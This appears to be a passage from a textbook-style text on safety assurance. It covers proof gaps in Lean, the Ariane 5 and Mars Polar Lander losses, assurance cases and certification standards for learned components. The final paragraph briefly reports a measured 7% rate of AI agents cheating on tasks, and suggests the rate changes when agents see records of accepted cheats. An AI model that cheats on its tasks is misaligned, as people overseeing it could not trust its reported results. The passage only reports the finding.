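These two studies are strong evidence that proofs remove the faults they cover. They also show where to look for the remaining faults, and recent discoveries fit the pattern. *who watches the watchers* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The fuzzing found a buffer overflow in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof didn't cover. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in a Lean function that cuts out pieces of text. The bug made Lean display a nonsensical short proof of the theorem as correct. The fault was not in the kernel, so a second, independent check of the proof is a sensible precaution and takes little effort.

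### Ariane 5 and Mars Polar Lander

Two spacecraft were lost, one certainly and the other probably, because software met a situation that its requirements had left out.

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. Its inertial reference unit, which tracks the rocket's position and movement, came from Ariane 4. The unit's software converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had analysed the conversion for Ariane 4 and left it without protection against larger values, partly to save processing time. The value stayed in range on Ariane 4 but exceeded it on Ariane 5, which built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast.

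The conversion failed, and the unit shut down. The conversion was part of a calculation that served no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5. The backup unit had failed in the same way a moment earlier because it was running the same software. The failed unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to one side, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

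The inquiry board, led by Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract: The Lessons of Ariane*, argued that an explicit contract on the conversion would have prevented the accident, because anyone reusing the code would have seen the limit. Garlington (1998) replied that writing the limit down would not have been enough, because reviewers would also have needed the new trajectory to compare it with, and their documents didn't include it. Garlington's objection seems right, since a contract makes an assumption visible but somebody still has to check it against the new system.

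NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, just before it was due to land. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory could identify only a probable cause. Sensors in the legs were meant to detect touchdown, but they could also produce a brief signal when the legs unfolded, about 1,500 metres up. The software probably stored this signal as a touchdown. When it began to act on touchdown signals, at 40 metres, it would have shut the engines down at once. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

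Engineers knew about the brief signals, and there was a system-level requirement to ignore them. The software requirements didn't describe them, so a proof that the software met its requirements would probably have succeeded. A test of the complete lander could have revealed the problem, but the sensors were wired incorrectly during that test, and nobody repeated the test after fixing the wiring.

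### Turning assumptions into claims

An assurance case is meant to prevent such gaps. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a claim about the whole system and divides that claim into smaller ones until each has its own evidence. Such cases became widespread in Britain after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988 and the public inquiry recommended them for offshore installations.

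A proof can support one step of this argument. If it shows that assumptions φ imply requirement ψ, the case still needs separate evidence that each part of φ is true and that ψ is the right requirement. For the warehouse cart, the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| If the claims below are true, the cart never hits anyone while moving | Stopping-distance proof |
| The governor's program limits the speed setting to 4 metres per second | Machine-checked proof |
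| The processor runs that program correctly, and the wheels match the speed setting | Hardware tests, calibration records |
| The brakes slow the cart by at least 3 metres per second every second | Measurements on the real floor, maintenance records |
| The detector reports anyone within 10 metres in 0.2 seconds | Tests in each kind of lighting and layout |
| Nobody comes into view closer than 10 metres away | A survey of the warehouse, rules about shelving |
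| Nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second | Observation of workers |
| "Never hits anyone while moving" covers the harms that matter | Hazard analysis |

Only the first two rows are proofs, and making proofs easier to produce does little to support the other six claims. Some of those six can also become false after approval, when somebody moves a shelf or the brakes wear out, so the assurance case has to list who will keep checking them.

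The proof still gives the argument a useful form. If it is correct, harm can occur only when at least one assumption φᵢ is false. The union bound then gives

P(harm) ≤ Σᵢ P(φᵢ is false) × P(harm, given that φᵢ is false).

Suppose that on one trip in 1,000 somebody steps out from behind a shelf less than 10 metres ahead, and the cart hits one in 50 of these people. These collisions alone contribute a risk of one in 50,000 per trip. If the target is one in a million, no improvement to the governor or its proof will help, and the engineers should move the shelves or slow the cart down.

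Other doubts are about facts that don't vary from trip to trip, such as whether the model of the processor is right. Engineers can express these as degrees of confidence. If they are 99% sure that the model is right, and the cart would harm someone at most once in 10,000 trips if the model were wrong, this doubt adds at most 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million, to the risk per trip. Engineers can get the one-in-10,000 figure from about 30,000 harmless trips, by the 3/p rule. Testing alone would need about three million trips to reach one in a million, so the proof reduces the testing a hundredfold. But the 99% is a judgement that nobody can measure precisely.

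An assurance case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its operators had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that it was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want developers to search for reasons each claim might be false and to record how they resolved them. For an argument built on proofs, such reasons include Kimina's impossible hypothesis and Chapar's duplicated messages.

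### Certifying parts separately

Suppliers would like to collect the evidence for claims about a part once and reuse it in many products. Rushby's *Modular Certification* (2002), a report for NASA, examines how this could work for aircraft. It starts from assume-guarantee reasoning, but ordinary assume-guarantee proofs describe parts that work, and a certifier also has to know what happens when a part fails.

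Rushby's solution is to give each part two sets of assumptions and guarantees, one for normal conditions and another for conditions in which a neighbour has failed. The supplier then has to show three things:

- **Safe function:** the part does its job safely in both sets of conditions.
- **True guarantees:** the part delivers what the other parts rely on.
- **Controlled failure:** if the part itself fails, the effects are no worse than its neighbours' contracts allow for.

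This works only if a failed part can't affect others except through its declared outputs. For example, two programs that share a processor must not be able to overwrite each other's memory or use up each other's processing time. Engineers call this partitioning. Without it, a fault in a cabin entertainment program could stop the flight controls, and no contract between the two would cover that failure.

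Ariane 5 lacked a contract for the abnormal case. The main computer had no suitable response to a failed inertial unit, and nothing stopped it from reading an error report as a flight measurement. Rushby's third condition would have required the supplier to describe what the unit sends when it fails, and the rocket's designers to show that the computer could handle that output.

Car makers already use a looser version of this idea. Their main safety standard, ISO 26262, lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context", a part designed without a particular vehicle in mind. The supplier writes down the safety requirements it expects for the part and the conditions it expects in the vehicle, and the car maker must then check these assumptions against the actual vehicle. A supplier of the distance estimator from the earlier braking example could assume clear weather, but a maker who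 sells the car in a foggy country would have to change the estimator, change the car or restrict its use.

Aviation authorities are more cautious. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart issue type certificates for aircraft, engines and propellers, and assess software only as part of one of these. This fits Leveson's view that safety is a property of whole systems. The same navigation program might be a convenience in one aircraft and the pilot's only protection against flying into a mountain in another, so how strong the evidence about the program must be depends on the aircraft.

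Regulators do not approve the components themselves, but suppliers can still reuse some of the evidence about them. FAA guidance from 2004 lets the developer of a reusable software component get credit for the parts of the approval process that it has completed. Each company that installs the component must complete the rest and show that its aircraft respects the component's stated limits. DO-333, a supplement to the main aviation software standard, also allows formal proof to replace some reviews and tests, but engineers must still test the compiled program on the computer that will run it.

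### Standards for learned parts

Existing software standards call for engineers to trace each piece of code to a requirement, but engineers cannot do this for the individual parameters of a trained network, so standards bodies have been writing separate rules for learned components.

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 for cars in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers who follow it must derive safety requirements for the learned part from those of the vehicle, define the inputs the part must handle, and show that the training and test data cover them. They must also analyse how the part's errors could lead to harm, present an assurance argument, and keep monitoring the part once cars are on the road. For the whole vehicle, they still need to follow ISO 26262 and its companion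 ISO 21448, which covers harm from parts that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation.

For aircraft, the industry standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE began work in 2019 on a joint document, ARP6983/ED-324. Its drafts cover models that engineers train in advance and then freeze, not systems that keep learning in flight. Developers must define the conditions in which the learned part will operate, justify the data, and verify both the trained model and the software and hardware that run it. The usual safety assessment of the whole aircraft determines how much evidence the learned part needs.

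Both documents resemble contracts, because developers must state a range of conditions and what the part should do within it. But the evidence required is mostly about data, testing and the development process. A developer can comply without proving that the part meets its specification, so compliance supports premise 4 only as far as the tests do. Freezing the model also helps with premise 4 by preventing later training from changing the part, although its inputs can still change.

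General-purpose AI models fit neither arrangement well. A developer who sells a language model doesn't know which tools a customer will connect to it or what will run alongside it, so the model resembles a safety element out of context. Aviation authorities examine every type of aircraft, but few regulators could examine every product that uses the model. The car industry's rule would at least make the developer state its assumptions. A developer who reported the 7% cheating rate that Vaid measured for agents working alone would have to add "assuming the agent sees no record of accepted cheats", and a customer whose agents share their work would know the figure doesn't apply.
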